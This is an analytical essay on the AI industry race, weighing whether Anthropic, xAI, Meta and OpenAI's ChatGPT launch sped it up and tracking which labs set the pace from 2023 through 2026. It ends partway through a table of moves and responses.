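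Patel asked what Anthropic would do when a single training run cost $10 billion. Amodei said that if keeping up became too expensive, the company should stop trying and work with weaker models, though he doubted it would learn enough from them quickly enough. Otherwise it would have to "just accept the trade offs". He hoped governments or the companies would decide to slow down at about that point, and said Anthropic would support this.

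Anthropic had described the trade-off frankly in 2023. It wrote that it had to do all it could to keep safety research from speeding up the release of dangerous systems, but that excessive caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated ones. It did not explain how anyone could tell whether safety research was speeding up dangerous releases.

*Anthropic AI made the right call* offers a different defence, arguing that Anthropic slows OpenAI down by catching up with it. If OpenAI alone has the best model, it can charge high prices and attract nearly all the investment. If three companies have similar models, investors can't tell who will win, so they divide their money and expect smaller profits from each.

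The argument assumes that the total amount of money stays roughly the same. Others on the forum doubted that Anthropic had made it harder for OpenAI to raise funds. Some of Anthropic's money might otherwise have gone to a careless start-up or into Google's own models, and some might not have gone into AI at all. Without knowing the proportions, nobody can say whether Anthropic's fundraising sped up the race or slowed it down.

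### The race to the top

Amodei told Perrigo that his choice in 2022 resembled the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory. Each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Amodei thought the market rewards AI companies that take risks and punishes those that hold back. He wanted to change the incentives so that "there is no prisoner's dilemma".

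He calls this plan the "race to the top". A company that competes successfully and is visibly careful should pressure the others to be careful too. Jack Clark, a co-founder who runs Anthropic's policy work, described the company's essential bet as showing that "a safer technology makes more money". That requires Anthropic to do well in the market, so Clark told Perrigo that he welcomed competition.

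The best evidence for the plan is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023. The company defined levels of danger, modelled on biology laboratories' safety levels, and pledged not to release models above a given level until it had strong enough safeguards. In March 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic's models were at the second level. A model would reach the third if, for instance, it could guide an unskilled person through work on biological weapons that would otherwise take a doctorate in virology.

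Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that "within a few months" the other companies had all done the same. That is roughly right for OpenAI, which published a similar framework in December 2023, but it understates the delay at Google DeepMind, which published one in May 2024. Governments were also asking AI companies for such policies around the time of the international AI safety summits in Britain and South Korea, so Anthropic was not the only influence. Still, Anthropic deserves some of the credit because it went first and showed what a policy could look like.

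In a second example, Amodei told Patel that Anthropic used to attract researchers with its interpretability work, and that other labs eventually noticed they were losing people and began similar work. He added that this was harder with cybersecurity, because a company has to keep much of that work quiet. The whole plan has the same problem. Rivals can be shamed into matching what job applicants and journalists can see, but outsiders rarely know how long a company tested a model or how many warnings it overruled.

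The policies are also voluntary. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, told Perrigo that they "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive" and that governments needed to set the limits. Anthropic weakened the case for relying on them when it changed its own policy in 2026, a change indicated by the title of the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

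The companies that adopted safety policies still went on building larger models, and in 2024 Perrigo described the whole industry, Anthropic included, as scaling up "at a breakneck pace". The race to the top may have made AI development somewhat safer at a given speed, but there is little sign that it slowed development down.

It is harder to show that Anthropic made its rivals go faster. The clearest early case is OpenAI's hurried release of ChatGPT in November 2022, before Anthropic had sold anything. After Claude 3, some observers expected OpenAI to rush out GPT-5, but OpenAI did not release it until August 2025. The prediction is therefore poor evidence of harm, though OpenAI may still have felt pressure and responded with smaller releases.

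Some critics accept that Anthropic had to stay in the race but say it should have behaved differently. In *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3*, a forum discussion of the release, one of them argued that the company should call for governments to enforce a worldwide pause, try to agree with other labs to slow down, and warn the public that AI might soon automate all office jobs, all of which it could do while continuing to compete.

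Anthropic gave officials some warning. Amodei told US senators in July 2023 that systems able to "create large-scale destruction" could exist as soon as 2025. But he told Perrigo the next year that he could not yet go to officials and declare a clear and present danger, because "I don't think it would be credible." He and Clark were also telling politicians that the United States had to stay ahead of China. Whatever its merits, that is an argument for going faster, and politicians were probably more receptive to it than to the warnings.

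### Musk and the pause letter

Musk called for a pause more publicly than any other founder. The open letter of March 2023 called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to develop shared safety rules that independent experts could check. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Musk was its most famous signatory, and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed it, but none of the leading labs paused.

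Musk already had his own AI company by then. IndustryWeek cited a state filing that gave X.AI's founding date as 9 March, 13 days before the date on the letter. Press reports in April added that he had been hiring engineers and buying chips for an AI project at Twitter, which he owned. Silicon Republic, citing Business Insider, put the purchase at 10,000 graphics processors, and reported that Musk was also courting investors in SpaceX and Tesla.

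The incorporation is stronger evidence than the chip purchase because the filing records its date. The reports described the purchase only as recent, so Musk may have bought the chips before or after he signed the letter. Within about a month of the letter's date, he was known to be assembling a company, staff and computers to compete with OpenAI.

Musk did not break the letter's terms, which covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. He had nothing close to that. But a six-month pause on those terms would have held back OpenAI and left a newcomer free to hire, buy chips and train a first model. His signature is consistent with a sincere belief in the pause or a wish for time to catch up, and he may well have had both motives. He had been warning about AI for years, which is evidence of sincerity, but he also had an old quarrel with Altman and had once tried to gain control of OpenAI.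 The other signatories' arguments do not depend on his motives.

His stated reasons for founding xAI changed in emphasis over the next few months. In April 2023 he told the television host Tucker Carlson that he wanted to build a "TruthGPT". He said OpenAI was training its chatbot to be politically correct, and that an AI trying to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because humans are an interesting part of the universe. At xAI's launch event in July he said he would pause the development of very advanced AI if he could, but this did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it well.

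The first reason is a theory about how to make AI safe, but Musk offered little evidence for it, and a system can be extremely curious about people without caring what happens to them. The second reason is close to Amodei's. It would be more persuasive if Musk had waited longer to see whether the call for a pause would fail, but he had set up xAI before most people had read the letter.

### Grok and Colossus

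xAI's first product put little pressure on anyone. When the company unveiled Grok in November 2023, its own test results placed the chatbot ahead of GPT-3.5 and behind GPT-4, which was almost eight months old. Musk promoted Grok partly on its sense of humour and its willingness to answer questions that other chatbots refused. If xAI had stopped there, the critics would have had a case about hypocrisy but hardly one about speed.

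Colossus, the data centre xAI opened in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, is a better reason to think the company mattered. By xAI's account, it installed 100,000 Nvidia graphics processors there in 122 days, after being told the job would take two years, and doubled the number in another 92. The supercomputer Microsoft built for OpenAI to train GPT-3 had 10,000 chips, the same number Musk reportedly bought in 2023. xAI brought in gas turbines to get enough power so quickly, and local residents and environmental groups objected to the pollution.

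A company can catch up on algorithms by hiring people and reading papers, but computing power usually takes years to build. xAI showed that a newcomer with enough money could build it in months, and rivals had to take that into account when planning their next data centres. The chips did not necessarily make xAI's models better than everyone else's, but they did make the company a serious competitor. Timelines' *Timeline of xAI* shows the company expanding beyond chatbots to a model for programmers and models of simulated worlds for games and robotics.

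xAI is no longer an independent start-up. In March 2025 Musk merged it with X, as he had renamed Twitter, and in February 2026 SpaceX, his rocket company, acquired the combined business. An AI lab that depends on outside investors has to slow down if they lose confidence in it. xAI can now draw on a company that earns money from launching rockets and selling satellite internet. The merger also left Musk in charge of the whole arrangement, so there is no obvious person inside it who could make him keep to his own warnings.

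### Meta's free models

Meta joined the race by giving its models away. In February 2023 it offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it online for anyone to download. That July Meta released Llama 2, which most businesses could use for free. This sped up the race differently from Anthropic's or xAI's entry, because start-ups could build on Meta's work without paying to train a model from scratch, and Meta could not recall a model that people had already copied. Altman had argued in 2022 that open releases would discourage others from building equally powerful models. Meta's releases may have discouraged a few small companies, but they also gave thousands of developers a model to improve. Meta is less open to the charge of hypocrisy, because its leaders had mostly played down warnings of catastrophe.

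### Comparing the two entrants

Amodei and Musk both warned repeatedly of the risks, so neither can say he didn't know about them. Musk reached more people and asked for more, since he signed a call for a specific pause. Amodei's warnings were more closely connected to what his company did. Before he had a chatbot to release, he said that labs should not race ahead, and when he had one, he waited to release it.

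Anthropic has shown much more restraint than xAI. It held back Claude for months after finishing it, probably giving up a lot by doing so, and then wrote a safety policy that larger companies imitated. Its restraint weakened as it grew, and by 2024 it was competing for first place. xAI has done nothing comparable to delaying Claude. It published a draft safety framework only in 2025, and that July it released a new model, Grok 4, without the safety report that leading labs usually publish at launch. It published the report in August.

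Yet Anthropic probably did more than xAI to speed up the race in its first two years. OpenAI seems to have hurried because of a rumour about Claude, and by March 2024 Anthropic had a model that could compete with the best. xAI added little before Colossus. Anthropic added to the pressure despite being careful, because rivals respond to how good a competitor's models are.

The critics are right that both companies made the race more crowded, but wrong to assume that knowing the danger always makes a founder's decision to join worse. That depends on what the founder does with the knowledge. Amodei gave up something valuable at least once because of his fears, which gives him a better excuse than Musk has.

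## Whether the race would have come anyway, and how much later

Amodei's claim that Anthropic gave the world a few extra months by holding Claude back depends on when somebody else would have released a popular chatbot. All four views depend on a similar guess, and it is the first point on which they disagree. People who blame OpenAI must assume that, without ChatGPT, a popular chatbot would have been delayed long enough to matter, while people who date the race from DeepMind or GPT-3 expect the delay would have been short.

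Whether the race would have come anyway depends on what OpenAI and other companies would have done instead. OpenAI could have kept to its plan and released a chatbot with GPT-4, it could have released no chatbot at all, or every company could have refused to go first. It is easy to argue that the race would still have happened if OpenAI had only postponed its launch, but much harder if the whole industry had held back.

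### If OpenAI had waited for GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. According to Reuters, OpenAI officials had considered launching a chat assistant alongside it that month. If they had waited until then, and nothing else had changed, the public would have got the chatbot about three and a half months later.

That figure assumes that GPT-4 would have come out on the same day without ChatGPT, but it might well have come out later. According to the sources for the March date, officials considered it "at one point", and Roose's column of 3 February, which Picciano reproduced, said only that GPT-4 was due some time that year.

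OpenAI also had a reason to wait. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discussed the risk that releasing the model would intensify racing between companies and lower their safety standards. OpenAI hired forecasters to predict how the timing and publicity of the launch would affect that risk, and they expected that waiting another six months would reduce it. OpenAI still released the model in March, after Google and Microsoft had announced chatbots. Without competing products to worry about, it might have been more willing to wait those six months, and the gap would then have been more than nine months.

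That seems unlikely, though. OpenAI had changed its plans over a rumour about Anthropic, so it would have struggled to hold back a better model for another six months while the rumour was still circulating. ChatGPT may even have slowed GPT-4 slightly, since OpenAI moved computing power away from later models to keep the chatbot running.

Microsoft could also have shortened the gap. It previewed the new Bing 69 days after ChatGPT's release, and it had been planning a chatbot since about May 2022. If it had launched on the same date without ChatGPT, people would have been talking to an OpenAI model by February 2023. But ChatGPT's success may have sped up the Bing launch too, and Microsoft's waiting list would have kept the audience small at first. A delay of two to six months seems reasonable, and three and a half is a fair guess.

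A later launch might have caused a bigger shock. GPT-4 was far better than the model behind ChatGPT, and people who had never used ChatGPT would have been unprepared for it. Google declared a code red over the weaker model. If GPT-4 had come first, Google would have been further behind and perhaps even less patient with its reviewers.

On the other hand, ChatGPT spread because it was free, and OpenAI offered GPT-4 only to paying users at first. Roose's sources did not say what the planned GPT-4 chatbots would have cost. A paid chatbot would have impressed Google's leaders, but in its first month it might not have reached millions of teenagers doing homework.

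### How much ChatGPT sped up AI development

Launching three months later wouldn't have delayed the technology by three months, because the labs would have kept training models in the meantime. Few people have tried to estimate the effect on the technology. The most detailed attempt began as an argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind ChatGPT.

Eight weeks after ChatGPT came out, Paul Christiano (2023) defended the work he had done at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). His post, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He thought others would have developed the method eventually. His "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

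Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, partly because it had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft.

When Christiano challenged the $10 billion figure, Habryka tested it with a rough calculation. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, including what large companies spent internally. He thought this total could vary by about half from year to year, and that the success or failure of particular products explained about half of that variation. Products would then explain $50 billion to $125 billion. For his figure to be right, ChatGPT had to account for 8% to 20% of that amount, which seemed plausible to him for the most successful AI product so far. The calculation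 shows that $10 billion is not absurd, but Habryka had picked the figure before he did the calculation.

Christiano first objected that if every event of similar importance had such a large effect, the effects would add up to far more variation than there was to explain. He dropped much of the objection once he saw how broadly Habryka was counting investment, since $10 billion was only 2% to 5% of that total. He also corrected his own reasoning by adding the squares of the effects instead of the effects themselves, since independent effects partly cancel out. A hundred events that each push investment up or down by $10 billion would typically move it by $100 billion overall (the square root of 100, times $10 billion), not $1 trillion.

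Christiano also estimated that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, artificial general intelligence would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks. He expected the extra money to go much more directly into building such systems than most AI spending does, and he gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had made the race far worse.

Habryka also raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half because of SimilarWeb's figure of 100 million monthly users, which was probably much too high. The rest of the numbers are informed guesses too, made before companies had spent most of the money, and Christiano was defending his own past work.

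Christiano suggested a more useful measure, how much investment ChatGPT brought forward and by how long, which can be checked against the launch dates. If ChatGPT made a lasting rise of $35 billion a year start 104 days early, the extra spending comes to about $10 billion. The $35 billion rise would have been 7% to 18% of Habryka's total for 2023, so his figure is at least compatible with a delay of three and a half months.

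A few months later, a critic of Holden Karnofsky gave a much higher estimate. Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023) argued that a careful AI company could do a lot of good while adding little to the speed of the field. The critic replied that Anthropic's existence had already brought transformative AI three to five months closer, mostly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it otherwise would have. The critic took the likely change in the release dates and assumed, without a calculation, that transformative AI would arrive earlier by at least as much, since each advance helps fund the next.

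Karnofsky rejected that assumption. He pointed out that the leading labs already had enough money to work at close to full speed between ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that GPT-4 would have been just as impressive if it had come first. A later start would also have delayed politicians' attention, which matters to anyone who hopes regulation will slow the race. Karnofsky had a stake in the question, since his wife, as he disclosed in the *Playbook*, is Anthropic's president and owned shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

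They disagree about what makes investors and executives act. If they respond to how good the best public model is, GPT-4 would have prompted them to act in March even if ChatGPT had not been released in November. If, once convinced, they need a certain amount of time to hire people, raise money and order chips, then starting in December rather than March gave them a real head start. Karnofsky thought the truth was somewhere in between.

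He is probably right about AI progress as a whole, where an effect of weeks is more plausible than one of several months. ChatGPT probably had a larger effect on the race between companies. Google began moving staff and changing its reviews in December 2022, before GPT-4 was public, and would have had little reason to do so then without ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had launched later, most of that hurry would have been delayed by about as long.

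### If OpenAI had released no chatbot

Suppose instead that OpenAI had kept selling its models to developers and never offered the public a chatbot. Whether another company could have taken its place depends partly on what made ChatGPT special.

Habryka thought ChatGPT's effect came mostly from training with human feedback, and that among labs focused on making AI more capable, only OpenAI and Anthropic had set this up. He overlooked DeepMind, which had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022. Christiano thought it mattered more that OpenAI had made ChatGPT for ordinary people to talk to, that anyone could try it easily, and that most people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect.

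OpenAI sold developers a model called text-davinci-002, which it had trained on written examples and highly rated answers. A few days before ChatGPT came out, it released text-davinci-003, which it had also trained against a reward model. Christiano said direct comparisons showed real but modest improvements. But another commenter, who had tried to hold conversations with the older model, found ChatGPT obviously better on the day it came out. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the training method, because OpenAI may have changed the training data at the same time.

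Bing's outbursts in February 2023 gave Habryka a better argument. Microsoft seemed to have trained Sydney without the method, and he thought no company could sell the resulting chatbot. Another participant replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Perhaps the method mattered more for making a chatbot presentable than for making it impressive. Lacking it would then have been a serious obstacle for a company with a reputation to lose, but it would not have stopped everybody, because any competent developer could have put text-davinci-003 in a chat window once it was on sale.

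Microsoft is the company most likely to have started the race in OpenAI's place. It had the plan and access to OpenAI's models, and Nadella wanted to challenge Google. If OpenAI had still been willing to supply GPT-4, Bing would probably have had a chatbot by the middle of 2023.

Anthropic had a finished model, and in early February 2023 it was reportedly in talks to raise $300 million. A company that needs that much money can't easily hold back its only product for years. But Anthropic had said it did not want to start a race, and without ChatGPT it would not have had the excuse that one had already begun. It was also little known to the public, so even a very good chatbot from Anthropic might have caught on slowly.

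Google is harder to judge. There was already some pressure inside the company to move before ChatGPT came out, including advice to Pichai from James Manyika, one of its senior vice presidents, but that advice was far from setting a launch date. Pichai has since said that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later. But NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* reports that in the same talk he said ChatGPT's launch had excited him because "I knew the window had shifted". If Google could launch only after OpenAI had shifted that window, a Google launch in early 2023 was much less certain than he made it sound.

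Meta was unwilling to go first after withdrawing Galactica, but it could have started the race by accident. Once LLaMA had leaked, outsiders could have built a popular chatbot on it without asking Meta.

Smaller companies were already releasing chatbots. Character.AI, founded by two engineers who had worked on LaMDA at Google, opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. Users liked them, and some of the people arguing with Christiano took them as evidence that a company could make an impressive chatbot mainly by training it on role-play and giving it a good description of its character. But neither Character.AI nor BlenderBot caused a code red at Google. To start the race in ChatGPT's place, a chatbot would have had to answer ordinary questions well and get the attention of a great many people.

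With this many candidates, some company would probably have started a public race by the end of 2023, six months to a year after ChatGPT did. The race seems to have had more than one sufficient cause, so removing ChatGPT would not have prevented it, though its date and character were less fixed. If Google had gone first, it would have done so when its own reviewers were ready, or at least when nobody could cite a competitor's success as an argument against them.

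### If no company had been willing to go first

By late 2022 several companies had models that could hold a conversation, and most were withholding them. This restraint looked fairly stable from inside any one company, but it would last only if all of them kept withholding their models.

Suppose that five companies each have a finished chatbot, and that each has a 5% chance of releasing it in any given month. Any one of them would have about an even chance of waiting more than a year. But at least one of the five would probably release its chatbot within three months, and the chance that all five would wait a full year is about 5%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why Google's long restraint was poor evidence that the industry could wait.

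The calculation treats the companies as independent, which they were not. They shared some fears, such as public embarrassment, and Galactica's failure gave all of them another reason to wait. That could have made the restraint last longer. But they also heard rumours about one another, and OpenAI's hurry in November suggests that hearing about a competitor's unreleased model could be enough to end it.

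Karnofsky thought restraint by people worried about AI could not achieve much, because most of those advancing the technology did not share the worry and would carry on. In July 2025, by then working at Anthropic, he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that if Anthropic announced a slowdown, its competitors would be delighted to have a better chance of winning. His critic in 2023 distrusted this kind of argument, because people who say others would have done the same thing tend to be too sure of it. The critic also denied that the field was crowded. In mid-2023, hardly anyone apart from OpenAI and Anthropic had released models at their level, so each company's decision still mattered.

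The critic's point is stronger for 2022 than for later years, and Karnofsky partly agreed. He said he had been considerably more negative about careful AI companies in mid-2022, when he feared this kind of acceleration, than after ChatGPT, when one more competitor seemed to add much less to it.

An agreement to wait might therefore have been useful in 2022, but it would have had to include Microsoft, whose chief executive was looking forward to a race. It would also have become harder to keep as models improved, because a company gives up far more by holding back a chatbot that can write working software than one that can't do arithmetic. Without a formal agreement or a law, the restraint might have lasted another year, but probably not much longer.

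### Documents that would settle the question

The most useful document would be OpenAI's launch schedule as it stood in early November 2022, before the order to release a chatbot in two weeks. It would show whether March was a firm date for the chat assistant or one of several possibilities. Sworn testimony from Schulman, who did not respond to Reuters, could establish how close his chat interface was to release before the rumours about Anthropic arrived. The forecasters' full predictions would also help, because the *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives the direction of their answers but not how much acceleration they expected a delay to prevent.

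The key evidence on Microsoft is its timetable for Bing from before 30 November 2022 and whatever permission OpenAI had given it to use GPT-4. If Microsoft had set a February 2023 launch date by then, ChatGPT gave the public its first popular chatbot only about ten weeks sooner than Bing would have.

Anthropic's board papers or investor presentations from the autumn of 2022 might state the conditions under which it would have released Claude. If they include a planned release date, that would weaken its claim that it was waiting for somebody else to release first.

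Google's plans for LaMDA matter most, because Google changed its behaviour more than any other company. If Pichai approved a public launch for the spring of 2023 before he heard of ChatGPT, OpenAI changed Google's schedule very little. If Manyika put his advice in writing, that record and Pichai's reply would show how hard Manyika was pushing and whether Pichai was listening.

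## Which company has set the pace since 2023

The four views also differ on whether the company that started the race has led it since. If OpenAI has led throughout, people who blame it for ChatGPT can reasonably blame it for much of what came later. If other companies have taken turns leading, the events of November 2022 explain less about why the race is still so fast, and the criticism of Google, Anthropic and xAI is stronger.

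### Four ways to measure the pace

Being first to release a new kind of capability is one sign that a company is setting the pace. But some new products have little effect, as Meta found with BlenderBot, and companies keep some of their best work private.

Another clue is how long rivals take to match a new model. The research group Epoch AI combines results from dozens of tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Catch-up times are easy to work out from Epoch's list of record-holders, but a short catch-up time may mean only that a rival was already building something similar. Many gaps between models' scores are also smaller than the margin of error.

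Spending on computing power shows who is trying hardest to get ahead, but a lab with a clever method may get better results while spending less.

As with the events of 2022, the best evidence that a company set the pace is a rival's change of plan. This evidence depends on leaks, so a company will look more easily alarmed by competitors if its employees talk to reporters.

### GPT-4 and Claude 3

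Epoch AI found that GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for roughly a year after March 2023. OpenAI, which had started the race, also set its pace during that year. The version of Gemini that Google released in December 2023 still scored about nine points below GPT-4. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took first place in early 2024 by about a third of a point. The uncertainty on each score was several points, so it is fairer to say that Anthropic had caught up. OpenAI retook first place less than six weeks later with an update to GPT-4 Turbo, and Anthropic regained it in June with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

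Those dates are weak evidence that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic, because OpenAI updated its models regularly and could have had this update ready anyway. Claude 3 showed investors and customers that another company could match OpenAI's best model, which probably mattered more than a third of a point.

### OpenAI's reasoning models

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. A reasoning model works through a problem in many steps before it answers. Labs train this ability largely by reinforcement learning, giving the model problems whose answers a computer can check and rewarding successful attempts.

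The better of the two models scored 6.6 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimated that the best non-reasoning models were gaining only about six points a year, so OpenAI had made about a year's progress at once. Since then, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year. Reasoning models may not explain all of the acceleration, because in a separate analysis Epoch dated it to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

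The Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, and Google released one the next day. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February. All three models scored higher than o1-preview, so OpenAI's rivals took four to five and a half months to match it.

There is better evidence than the dates that Anthropic followed OpenAI into reasoning models. Three people told Reuters that Amodei moved researchers onto them around late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success. They spoke anonymously and more than a year later, but their account is specific and fits the release of Claude 3.7 a few months after the move. Two years earlier the influence had run the other way, when rumours about Anthropic made OpenAI hurry.

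### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's R1 frightened investors more than any other model from a company that never held the lead. Quartz reported that DeepSeek claimed to have trained its model for under $6 million, and that the share price of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, plummeted. If a small company could match OpenAI that cheaply, American companies might have been spending far too much.

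R1 fell slightly short of OpenAI on Epoch AI's index, scoring three points below the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released five weeks earlier. Epoch also found that every record-holder since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months and never by less than four.

Altman responded to DeepSeek's R1 within about a week, posting that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, 11 days after R1. It had already announced the o3 models in December, so DeepSeek could at most have changed the launch date.

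DeepSeek didn't persuade the big American labs to spend less. OpenAI's data centres used about 0.6 gigawatts of power at the end of 2024 and 1.9 a year later, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A cheaper method lets a company with a small budget catch up, but richer companies can use it too and still buy more chips.

### OpenAI's code red

OpenAI had a strong reputation going into the summer of 2025, but GPT-5 damaged it. Quartz reported that users found the model mislabelled maps and failed at basic algebra. On prediction markets, where people bet on future events, the odds that OpenAI had the best model fell from 75% to 14% in an hour. Yet GPT-5 set a new record on Epoch's index, so the bettors seem to have judged it against expectations that had built up over nearly two years.

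Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November and took the record. It also put the model straight into its search engine and much of the rest of its business, where it could reach billions of people. On 1 December, Altman declared a code red in a memo to staff, writing, "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT." Goldman, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI would move resources to improving ChatGPT and delay other projects, including its plans for advertising.

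The memo is strong evidence that Google was setting the pace. Altman wrote it at the time, as head of the company, and in it he postponed a planned source of revenue even though the company was losing money. A week earlier he had warned employees to expect "rough vibes" because of Google.

The memo also promised that a new reasoning model, which had beaten Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests, would come out the following week. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, and its most powerful version retook the record, which Google had held for 23 days. OpenAI must have built most of that model before Gemini 3 appeared, so the code red can't have produced it, though it may have changed the launch date and what employees did over the winter.

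Altman was worried about user numbers at least as much as test scores. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, while Gemini had reached 650 million monthly users. Those figures aren't directly comparable, but Google was catching up in the business that brought in most of OpenAI's revenue.

### Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic changed OpenAI's plans without having the top model on the index. OpenAI or Google made every record-holding model from September 2024 until June 2026. But in late 2025 Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, its tool for writing software, and Reuters reported that its relationship with OpenAI then reversed. OpenAI, which had focused on consumers, put more effort into selling to businesses and moved resources into its own coding tool, Codex.

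Reuters did not date OpenAI's decision, so the lag could be anything up to about six months. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model that set a record on the index, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the same day. As with GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, the shared date doesn't show who was reacting to whom, though both companies were competing for programmers. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI testing company Arena, told Reuters that people now expect a release from either company to be followed soon by one from the other.

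OpenAI had good commercial reasons to follow. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, put Anthropic's share of business spending on direct access to language models at 55%, nearly double OpenAI's. The figure comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, and leaves out much of what Google sells as part of larger packages. Even if 55% is somewhat too high, a company that trains the best general model can evidently still lose its most profitable customers.

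### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find security flaws in software without human help. Partners in a programme called Project Glasswing used it to find and fix bugs before any public release. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

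Software companies were probably the first to change their behaviour in this case, because they had to repair their products. There is less evidence that rival labs changed theirs. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That was about five months after Anthropic's announcement, but OpenAI may have been on course to reach that level anyway.

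The index may also leave out the strongest model. Mythos Preview is not among Epoch's record-holders, so Anthropic may have had the strongest model in April while OpenAI held the public record. Anthropic took that record on 9 June with Claude Fable 5. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic then suspended access to the model after a US government directive, so for a time customers could not use the leading model.

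That summer Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the leading labs seemed almost to have paused. OpenAI ended the lull in September with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* called the most intelligent model in the world. By 29 September OpenAI was selling, at a fifth of Astra's price, a model it described as nearly as intelligent.

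OpenAI had been using Astra internally before then. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, wrote that it had made his team so much more productive that they moved some plans from mid-2027 to OpenAI's autumn developer conference (quoted in Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). Sottiaux was promoting a product and gave no measurements. But if he is even roughly right, labs now speed up because of their own unreleased models as well as their rivals' public ones, and outsiders will notice only months later.

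Anthropic took about ten weeks to respond. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174 by 11 November. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had matched that score by 26 November, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

Free-to-download models have kept close behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the leading closed models. That puts the matching closed model at 1 September, which suggests that Kimi matched Astra's score.

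### The stock market listings

OpenAI and Anthropic have also raced for money. In May 2026 many advisers expected OpenAI to start going public first. Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially with US regulators, and OpenAI followed a week later.

OpenAI must have been working on the filing already, because no company prepares one like it in a week. But three people told Reuters that Altman had clashed with his finance chief, Sarah Friar, over whether OpenAI could meet the requirements for a listing so quickly. They said he told her to figure it out or find bankers and lawyers who could. Friar later told advisers that the leadership agreed on the timing, and Altman said publicly that he did not want to rush. Executives at both companies pressed their bankers for news of the other's plans, and some banks separated their teams to prevent leaks.

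Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, beating the $75 billion record that SpaceX, xAI's owner, set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. OpenAI has not listed yet, and Pejic argued that Anthropic's listing had made it harder for OpenAI to do so because investors can now compare the two. In the third quarter, Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue and OpenAI had $10 billion, while OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times as large as Anthropic's.

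The revenue gap is probably smaller than it looks. Anthropic counts everything customers pay, including the part it passes on to cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI leaves out Microsoft's share. Anthropic says its method is correct because it is the main seller. However the revenue is counted, Anthropic now has a source of money that OpenAI lacks.

The commentators disagreed about who was left in the race. Parekh called it a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight days later, Pejic also called it a two-horse race, but between Anthropic and Google.

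### Moves and responses

The table lists the main moves and what followed. The lags run from the move to the response, mostly by Epoch's release dates.

| Move | Response | Lag | Evidence of a reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Anthropic matches it with Claude 3 Opus, early 2024 | About a year | Mostly the dates and scores |
| Claude 3 Opus, early 2024 | OpenAI retakes the lead with GPT-4 Turbo, 9 April 2024 | Under six weeks | Dates only |
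| OpenAI's o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | Anthropic redirects researchers, then releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | 165 days to the release | Three anonymous sources (Reuters) |
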